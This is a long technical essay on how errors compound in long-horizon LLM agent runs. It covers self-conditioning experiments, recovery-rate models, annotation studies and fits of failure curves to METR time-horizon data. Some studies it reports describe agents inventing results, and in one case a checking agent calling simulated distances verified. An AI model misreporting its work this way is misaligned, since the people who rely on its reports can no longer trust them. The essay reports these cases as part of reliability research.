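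The first turn is not quite a fair baseline, because the total starts at zero and the first answer is just a number from the dictionary. Later totals also tend to be larger, typically several hundred after 100 turns. Harder sums may therefore explain some of the early drop.

### Planted errors

Accuracy per turn kept falling as the runs went on. The growing context or the models' own mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100. By this measure, an answer could count as correct even if it built on a wrong total.

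With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. They had no errors to copy, so the decline must have come from the longer context or the harder sums. It was smaller in larger models and nearly disappeared in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters. But even in these models, accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue text in the most probable way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation.

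Planting the errors matters because errors in ordinary runs could also cluster if some runs were harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of evidence on agents, accepts the planted-history design as support for a causal claim but warns that task difficulty may explain part of the pattern in most other studies.

Errors that cause more errors don't change the number of flawless runs, though, so self-conditioning can't explain the horizon of 15 turns. Self-conditioning matters if the task tolerates some errors or the model has a chance to repair them.

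The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to approach each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If they recalculated the total from the words, which were still in the context, the result may not extend to tasks where a model can't recompute the current state.

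Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning, although the researchers had to generate the reasoning in the models' history artificially. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This evidence is weaker because whether a step in such a run was right is often a matter of opinion.

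### How many steps fit in one answer

In another experiment, the model received a whole list of words at once and had to give only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the error rate implied by that length, assuming that the rate is constant and errors are independent.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
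|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled over 100.

The researchers tested the leading models on 20 to 50 samples each, which gives a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points at 80% success. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5's lead is too large for that. A model can also add the numbers in a list in any order, or in groups, so the 2,176 additions need not each depend on the one before.

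All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. Scores still fell as the number of stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it had on short sequences, though its score fell less when it used OpenAI's coding tool Codex. These scores don't show how accuracy changed from one stage to the next, so they can't replace a new running-sum test.

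### Which part of the step fails

A step usually has several parts, and they may not all get worse together. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code and two numbers. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, the record's code, and the sum of its two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum.

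In 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong. The hazard rate for wrong codes and sums stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per record, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. For duplicates, the hazard rate rose from 0.19% in the first 200 records to 1.1% in the rest.

Some of the later questions were harder, so length alone may not explain all of the decline. A code can repeat one from 150 or 300 records earlier only late in the run, and the model did not miss more repeats from 5 or 40 records back as the run went on. It did report new codes as duplicates more often, with one false alarm in 3,860 new codes before record 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it.

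Serval also planted an error by raising the count by 10 in one line of the history. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about 20 records later. The model made no further mistakes by Sinha and colleagues' definition, because it correctly added 1 to the previous count each time. An error can therefore make the final result wrong without causing any new errors, and step accuracy alone would not reveal it. When each new message included the true count, the model corrected its count within two records.

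The model's count had been perfect, but it lost count in every run when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. Its errors on codes and sums hardly changed.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a longer chain of dependent steps by having the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of checksum, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call in the right order. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were exactly right. If errors were constant and independent, that would imply an accuracy of 99.75% per call and a 50% horizon of about 280 calls. But another 71 runs, some abandoned during development, never produced an answer. Counting those as failures lowers the implied accuracy to 99.2% and the horizon to 84 calls.

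The errors were clearly not independent, because seven of the long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the 64-round procedure. The model also failed when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the context. When they moved the same text into its visible messages, it usually failed within the first 24 calls. The thinking models in the running-sum experiment did well without their earlier reasoning, but these failures make it unsafe to assume that deleting it helps or is even harmless.

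### Does success follow pⁿ?

Other studies record only whether a whole run succeeded and compare success rates at different lengths. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools. The models shifted each letter of a string to the next one in an alphabet, added long numbers, and multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant error rate fitted badly in all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than pⁿ predicts. Hou and colleagues fitted this formula, where N is the number of items in the string:

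success = e^(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

Here β₀ is a basic error rate, and α measures how quickly the average error rate grows with length. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the usual exponential decline. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The table uses invented values of 0.001 for β₀ and 1.02 for α, and compares the formula with a forecast by someone who has tested only 50 items and assumes step accuracy is constant.

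| Items | Success by the formula | Forecast from the 50-item result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 49% | 77% |
| 150 | 6% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.003% | 59% |

A stretched exponential, e^(−(N/N₀)^γ), fitted the drop better than the formula did in 14 of the 19 cases. The different formulas agreed closely on the length at which success falls to 50%, so that length is more trustworthy than α or any forecast far beyond the data. Each prompt contained ten problems, so strings of 100 items required a reply of about 1,000 items. Because N is the length of the whole string, the results don't show whether errors become more common towards the end of a long string or are more common throughout it.

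Splitting the work in two also tests whether errors are constant and independent. If they are, splitting should not change the success rate, because p^(N/2) × p^(N/2) = p^N. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied its symbol strings in two halves, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a gentler decline, in which the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γd/L. Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ sets how fast it rises, and L is roughly the number of steps over which a model can still use its earlier work well. When the error rates are small, success over n steps is then about

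e^(−ε₀n − γn²/(2L))

The n² term makes little difference over the 60 steps the study measured, but it would come to dominate in much longer runs.

The evidence from agents is less clear. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and concluded that success falls faster than pⁿ. One of their examples, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If long tasks take four times as many steps, it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models completed more of the long tasks than expected. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have completed 74% and completed 85%.

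The factor of four is also an assumption. Khanal and colleagues grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and note that document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Mixed difficulty also distorts the prediction. Suppose a model always completes the easy half of a set of short tasks and has a 50% chance of completing each of the others, for an average of 75%. If every task becomes four times as long, applying pⁿ to the average predicts 32%, but the model completes 53%, because it still never fails on the easy half.

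The same kind of mixture may explain the results in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested five older models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps and reports that pⁿ fits throughout. In one task, which involves rearranging a small grid, the fitted step accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.929. With that accuracy, pⁿ predicts success rates of 69%, 48% and 2.5% for 5, 10 and 50 steps, but the observed rates were 58%, 25% and 10%. Success fell faster than predicted at first and then levelled off. In addition, about a fifth of the model's correct answers on this task came after a mistake in its working, whereas under pⁿ any mistake makes the final answer wrong.

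Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared three shapes of decline for nine models on four tasks: geometric (pⁿ), a straight line and a sudden cliff. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the study appeared in September 2026. The geometric shape fitted best in 28 of 36 cases, but this doesn't establish that step accuracy was constant, since it only had to fit better than the other two. In a task where models followed a chain of links with a tool, Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-link chains. At a constant accuracy per link, it would have completed 76% of the 16-link chains, but it completed 13%.

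Mittal also reports that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. If the scoring compared each step with the state an error-free run would be in, some of this decline was inevitable. With a constant error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, only 37% of runs are still in that state after 100 steps, even though each step is 99% accurate given the state the run is actually in.

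Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are not usable. They give success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks, based on a mean step accuracy of 0.61. But 0.61⁸ is 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is almost zero. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce the higher figures if some combinations had almost perfect step accuracy, but that average would not describe any particular model.

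The studies also disagree about shortening the context. Mittal found that success fell faster with length when the history was cut, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the latest turns helped Gemma 3 12B keep a running sum. In that task, a model needs to carry forward only the latest total. Mittal argues that the cuts hurt because they removed the models' own earlier reasoning, which the models still needed.

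### Running the test

Someone who wants to know whether pⁿ is safe for a particular model and task can test it in five stages:

1. Define a step that a program can judge, such as one ledger entry, and make the steps equally hard at every position. Use the same temperature, tools and thinking settings as in the real task.
2. Score each step given the actual state, so that one early mistake doesn't make every later step count as wrong. Record separately whether the state itself is true, to catch errors like the count that stayed 10 too high.
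3. Plot accuracy by position, in blocks. With 100 runs and blocks of 20 steps, each block contains 2,000 steps, and an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.2 points if errors are independent. Errors usually cluster within runs, so the real uncertainty is larger, and one should estimate it by resampling whole runs. Draw a second line using only the runs with no error so far, which gives the hazard rate.
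4. Compare the share of flawless runs with pⁿ, taking p from the first block. Suppose that in runs without earlier errors, accuracy is 99% for the first 50 steps and 97% for the next 50. The first figure alone predicts 37% flawless runs over 100 steps, but the real share is 13%.
5. Replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones and measure the late steps again. Then plant errors at several rates.

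The comparison in the last stage helps to identify the cause:

| Late accuracy with the model's own history | Late accuracy with a corrected history | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As high as at the start | As high as at the start | Step accuracy is roughly constant |
| Lower | As high as at the start | Earlier errors cause new ones |
| Lower | Equally low | The context is too long, or the later steps are harder |
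| Lower | Partly restored | Both |

Correcting the history is simple for a running sum, because the history contains the whole state. An agent also changes files and databases, and editing the transcript doesn't remove the error from them. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks in which another agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. With an honest note about the mistake, it was 66%, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. A corrected-history test on an agent therefore has to correct the files and databases as well as the transcript.

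## Counting errors and recoveries in agent runs

A running total is right or wrong at each turn, but an agent's mistake can last for many turns if the agent doesn't notice and undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone counting correct steps might count nearly all of those turns as correct, since waiting is reasonable after asking a question.

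### A model with three states

A simple model of an agent run has three states: clean, contaminated and failed. A contaminated run contains an error that will spoil the result unless the agent fixes it. A failed run can no longer succeed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

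Let C be the average number of steps to failure from a clean state, and D the average from a contaminated one. Each is one step plus the average number still to come:

C = 1 + (1 − q)C + qD

D = 1 + rC + (1 − r − b)D

The first equation gives D = C − 1/q. Putting that into the second gives

C = (q + r + b)/(qb)

With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, a run lasts 53 steps on average if the agent never recovers, and 387 if r = 0.5. The first error comes after about 33 steps on average in both cases. Runs with recovery last longer because an error ends in failure with probability b/(r + b), which is 1 when r = 0 and 1/11 when r = 0.5.

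The table also shows the chance that a run is clean at step 100, which is the chance of success if the task ends there.

| q | r | b | Errors that end in failure | Mean steps to failure | Clean at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 100% | 53 | 5% |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.05 | 100% | 87 | 22% |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% | 120 | 36% |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% | 387 | 73% |

Here, a 10% chance of recovery per step helps more than halving the rate of new errors. Multiplying the step accuracies gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, which is right only for the first row. In all three rows where q is 0.03, 95% of runs contain an error by step 100.

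Recovery slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the last row, the chance that a run is clean falls to 7% by step 1,000. Miranda's prediction that the success rate levels off holds only if b is zero, meaning that no error is final. The share of clean runs then settles at r/(q + r), which is 94% for the last row's q and r.

Mean steps to failure can also mislead on its own. If r is zero and b falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the mean rises from 53 steps to 133 because the agent carries its errors for longer before failing, but still only 5% of runs are clean at step 100.

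### What annotators found in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 1,851 agent runs on terminal tasks, 565 on repairing real software and 102 on biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. The biology runs came from eight models in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, up to GPT-5.5.

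A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the information it had at the time and that led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the terminal and software runs, the researchers also checked existing labels for every step. They then used two Gemini models to classify the mistakes and assess how the agents reacted.

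| Among runs with a first mistake | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| The first mistake was in reasoning or planning | 46% | Gemini |
| The agent never recovered, so the task stayed unsolved | 69.5% | Human labels and the task's own scoring |
| The agent never acknowledged the mistake | 38.5% | Gemini |
| The agent kept acting without correcting it | 72.6% | Gemini |

The last three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, so an agent that makes a mistake, doesn't notice it and continues until it fails is less typical than one would expect from the separate figures. Mistakes in actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Many of these action mistakes followed from an earlier wrong belief or plan.

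After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests can expose an error in a program and confirm its repair. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. An agent may know that something is wrong but have no way to find out what would fix it.

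The model can roughly illustrate how this difference affects run length. If 72% and 19% are the shares of errors that agents eventually repair, r/(r + b), then with b = 0.05 the recovery rates are about 13% and 1% per step. With q = 0.03, the mean run lengths are 139 and 61 steps. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the agents in the study, because real runs end after a limited number of steps and may contain several errors.

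Counting only flawless runs would have understated what the agents could do, because 44% of the solved software runs and 23% of the solved terminal runs contained a labelled mistake.

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. This clustering resembles self-conditioning, though a hard task or a broken file could also cause it. These rates don't give q and r directly, because a correct step after a wrong one doesn't mean that the agent has repaired the error. For example, an agent can write a correct function that relies on a wrong assumption. In terminal runs, the step after a mistake was correct 42% of the time, more than twice the share of runs with a mistake that went on to solve the task.

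The three states also leave out some failures. In about 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no wrong step, and the researchers describe these failures as building up gradually. The three-state model has no direct path from clean to failed, so anyone fitting it to these runs must add one or look harder for the error. The researchers call their recovery and noticing results "directional" because they rest on smaller samples. Most of the language models in the study are also now well behind the best available.

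### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors in more detail, using 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most runs came from Magentic-One, in which one agent directs several specialists, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team. The study compares the systems, not the language models inside them. Claude annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one in full.

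In failed runs, the error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In 42% of these errors, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision, and in 26% it invented facts or results.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

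We can infer little about r from that last result, because the study looked only at failures. A run in which the agent fixed its one serious error would probably have succeeded, and so would not be in the sample. Even the failed runs show signs of such repairs. People had already labelled a decisive mistake in 88 of them, and in 11 of those Claude placed the origin of the failure later. In most of the 11, the agent had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed because of another.

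People also need to check the annotation. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude marked an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. Two careful annotators could therefore get quite different values for how long a run stays contaminated.

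### Where agents break in different kinds of work

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot with two arms. Success on websites collapsed after very few additions, while the agents kept succeeding through more additions on databases and operating systems.

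In the robot tests, the model had no chance to recover from errors (r was zero) because it wrote the whole plan before the robot moved. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% on longer ones. If each level had added one equally hard and independent subtask, the last figure would be 74%. Combining subtasks evidently created new ways to fail. One plan, for example, had the robot grasp a second cube while still holding the first.

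A model judge attributed 72.5% of failures to problems in carrying out the task, such as poor planning, misunderstood instructions and accumulated mistakes. It attributed the rest to lost information, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. The researchers compared the judge with a person on 40 runs and found good agreement, but that is a small sample for seven categories in four kinds of work. The decline on websites and operating systems may also look steeper than it is, because the starting tasks were ones that GPT-5-mini had solved every time, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

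These results don't give a value for r, but they show why a single recovery rate for agents would be of little use. The chances of seeing and undoing a mistake are very different for a website, a database and a robot arm.

### Looking ahead

An agent may also recover more often if it considers where its next actions lead. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They used Llama 3.1 8B by default, and Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in wider comparisons.

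The simplest agent took the link with the best score at each step. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths but still ranked them by the scores so far. Lookahead followed each link for two steps before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated several paths up to three steps deep and used the score of each whole path to update its rating of the first link. It then took one step and planned again.

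| Method | Reached the answer after the first error | Average step of the first error | Chose a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next link | 5.4% | 1.6 | 56% |
| Beam search | 11.4% | 2.0 | 72% |
| Lookahead | 22.4% | 2.8 | 24% |
| FLARE | 29.7% | 3.2 | 18% |

A trap is a link that looks good at first but leads to a much worse position. An error is the first departure from every optimal path. Looking ahead delayed errors and made recovery several times as common, so both q and r appear to have improved.

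However, the comparison doesn't isolate r. An agent that avoids the worst traps makes milder errors, so it can recover more often without being any better at repairing errors. When the researchers forced every method to begin with a trap, they all failed. A fairer test of recovery would start every method from the same set of recoverable errors.

The setting was also unusually favorable to planning. The agent could see the available links and simulate them exactly, and the part of the database it received always contained the answer. FLARE also seems to help outside such databases. In a text-based household game, it raised the success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, though an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without it.

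### What to record in a run log

Estimating the three rates requires a record of when an error was present, as well as when the agent did something wrong. A useful log contains:

- every action and tool response, with saved copies of the files, database entries and notes that the agent could change
- the step at which each error entered, which a reader can often identify only by working back from the damage
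- the first evidence against the error, and whether the agent mentioned it or acted on it
- the step at which the error was gone from the files, the database and the agent's plan, whatever the agent said about having fixed it
- how the run ended: a correct result, a breakdown, a wrong result that the agent submitted, a step limit, or a crash in the surrounding software

Crashes need their own category, because counting them as breakdowns caused by an earlier error would inflate b. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* scanned 58 Magentic-One runs. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the directing agent, and in 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

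With each step marked as starting clean or contaminated, the estimates are simple:

q = errors introduced / clean steps

r = recoveries / contaminated steps

b = breakdowns / contaminated steps

Suppose that 200 runs contain 6,000 clean steps, 1,000 contaminated steps and 180 errors. The agents recover from 100 of the errors, 50 lead to breakdowns, and 30 are still present when the run ends. Then q is 180/6,000, or 3%, r is 100/1,000, or 10%, and b is 50/1,000, or 5%. The 30 errors still present at the end add to the contaminated steps but not to the recoveries or breakdowns, and their runs count as unsuccessful if the agent submits the result.

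Now suppose another 60 runs each contained an error that nobody noticed, which lasted 15 steps and was still there when the run ended. The first column below treats those runs as clean.

| | Silent errors missed | Silent errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Clean steps | 6,000 | 5,100 |
| Contaminated steps | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| q | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| r | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| b | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Mean steps to failure | 120 | 102 |
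| Clean at step 100 | 36% | 22% |
| Successful runs out of 200 | 120 | 60 |

Missing the silent errors makes q too low and r too high. It also makes b too high, because people are more likely to see errors that break something. The mean number of steps to failure changes little, but the number of real successes halves.

Silent errors are common enough to matter. Rahman and colleagues found that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, so checking only the last step would have missed all of those failures. Part of the 84% is true by definition, because a failed run with no labelled mistake must end on a correct step.

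A passing test may not mean that an agent recovered. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes an audit of repairs counted as successful on the software benchmark SWE-bench, in which 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak. Counting such runs as recoveries makes r too high. Checking a random sample of apparent successes more strictly helps estimate how many to remove.

Having a model label the whole log is cheaper, but it adds errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 also marked many correct software runs as faulty, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty ones. People should therefore label a random sample of runs by hand, including some that seem successful, and use it to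 correct the model's counts.

### Checking that the rates are constant

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits models of this kind to agent logs, with more intermediate states and separate endings for success and failure. It warns that the results are meaningful only if the data support the assumption that a run's next state depends only on its current state. A simple check is to compare r soon after an error with r ten steps later. If agents repair most errors immediately and almost never repair the rest, a single recovery rate doesn't accurately describe either group of errors.

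Suppose that half of all errors are obvious, with an r of 0.5, and half are silent, with an r of zero. Averaging the two values gives an r of 0.25, which implies a mean of 220 steps to failure when q is 0.03 and b is 0.05. The true mean is 81, because silent errors last much longer and always end in failure. Dividing all recoveries by all contaminated steps gives an r of 0.042 and the correct mean, but it doesn't show that half of the errors are never repaired.

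Some long runs seem to divide this way. *The Horizon Gap* describes an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely escaped. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context filling up. The log for such an agent should record separate recovery rates for ordinary mistakes and for loops, since a high average could come entirely from recoveries from ordinary mistakes.

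## Fitting success against task length

Labelling every error in an agent's run is slow, and careful labellers can disagree. It is much easier to record only whether each run succeeded, plot the success rate against task length, and find the length at which the rate falls to 50%. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made this length, called the time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. Several analysts have also used the shape of the curve to infer whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, which is much harder to establish than the horizon.

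### How METR measures a horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, uses tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

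ln(success rate / failure rate) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, and α and β are constants for each model. In terms of the 50% horizon T, the same curve is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

where b is β divided by ln 2. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

METR measures task length by how long a person takes, not by tokens, tool calls or the agent's own working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less time.

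METR does not count work as one long task if it splits easily into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with a one-week horizon may therefore be unable to complete a thousand short jobs without a mistake.

### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the decline in success. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again measured in human time. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes as steps, and it gives

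success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord calls T, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

Ord's constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one constant instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also pointed out that halving the hazard rate would double both horizons, which would explain why METR found almost identical doubling times for them (213 and 212 days). But any curve that stretches without changing shape would also give equal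 doubling times, so the match is not evidence for a constant hazard in particular.

People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

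### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a constant k for the change in hazard:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls with length if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Hamilton's values of k were around 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, each doubling of length reduces the hazard rate by 24%. A k of 0.37 predicts that people succeed on 22% of 12-hour tasks, which is close to what METR observed.

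Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. Better models had longer horizons, but their values of k were not noticeably different.

The table compares the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of T. The log-logistic column uses b = 1, which matches the 4-to-1 ratio of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons.

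| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at T/4 | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Success at 4T | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success at 16T | 0.002% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 90% horizon | T/7 | T/23 | T/9 |
| 99% horizon | T/69 | T/1,160 | T/99 |

If T is one hour, the 99% horizons are 52 seconds, 3 seconds and 36 seconds. The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree at T and 4T, but their 99% horizons, 3 and 36 seconds, differ by a factor of 12. Ord gives the difference as a factor of 20 for the curves fitted to METR's data. The 99% horizon also depends heavily on k. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range of k for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the 99% horizon is T/110.

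These differences affect forecasts of when models will be reliable. To reach the present value of T, the 99% horizon has to double 6.1 times with a constant hazard, 6.6 times with the log-logistic curve and 10.2 times with the Weibull. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 2, 2.2 or 3.4 years, assuming that the curve's shape doesn't change.

### Why the data do not decide

According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. He still slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

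The two curves differ most where METR has the least data. On tasks of length T/99, the log-logistic curve predicts that 1% of attempts fail, and the Weibull predicts 4.3%. Over 300 such tasks, that would be 3 failures or 13. Testing this on a model with a one-hour horizon would require 300 different tasks that each take a person 36 seconds, and three broken tasks would double the lower count. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons: it would need many more very short tasks, and faulty tasks would have a large effect.

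Long tasks don't help much either. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, 16T is 192 hours, but the longest tasks in the suite METR used until late 2026 took about 30 hours.

### Easy and hard tasks

A curve fitted to many tasks can show a falling hazard rate even if the rate never falls within any of them. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose that a model never makes an error on half the tasks in a suite, and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy at the first step is 99%. Over 100 steps, its success rate is

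0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 57%

If every step had an accuracy of 99%, 37% of runs would complete 100 steps without an error. The hazard rate for the whole suite, which is the chance that a run still going fails at the next step, falls from 1% at the first step to 0.24% at the hundredth, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on tasks that suit the model.

The overall rate can fall even while errors become more common within runs. Suppose that on the harder half, the error rate rises steadily from 2% at the first step to 4% at the hundredth. The hazard rate for the whole suite still falls, from 1% to 0.19%. A Weibull k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with the rising error rates that researchers found in controlled runs. (METR compares different tasks at each length instead of following one set of runs, but the arithmetic is the same if every length has the same mixture of easy and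 hard tasks.)

METR's results show that an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. METR ran a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only 3% of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

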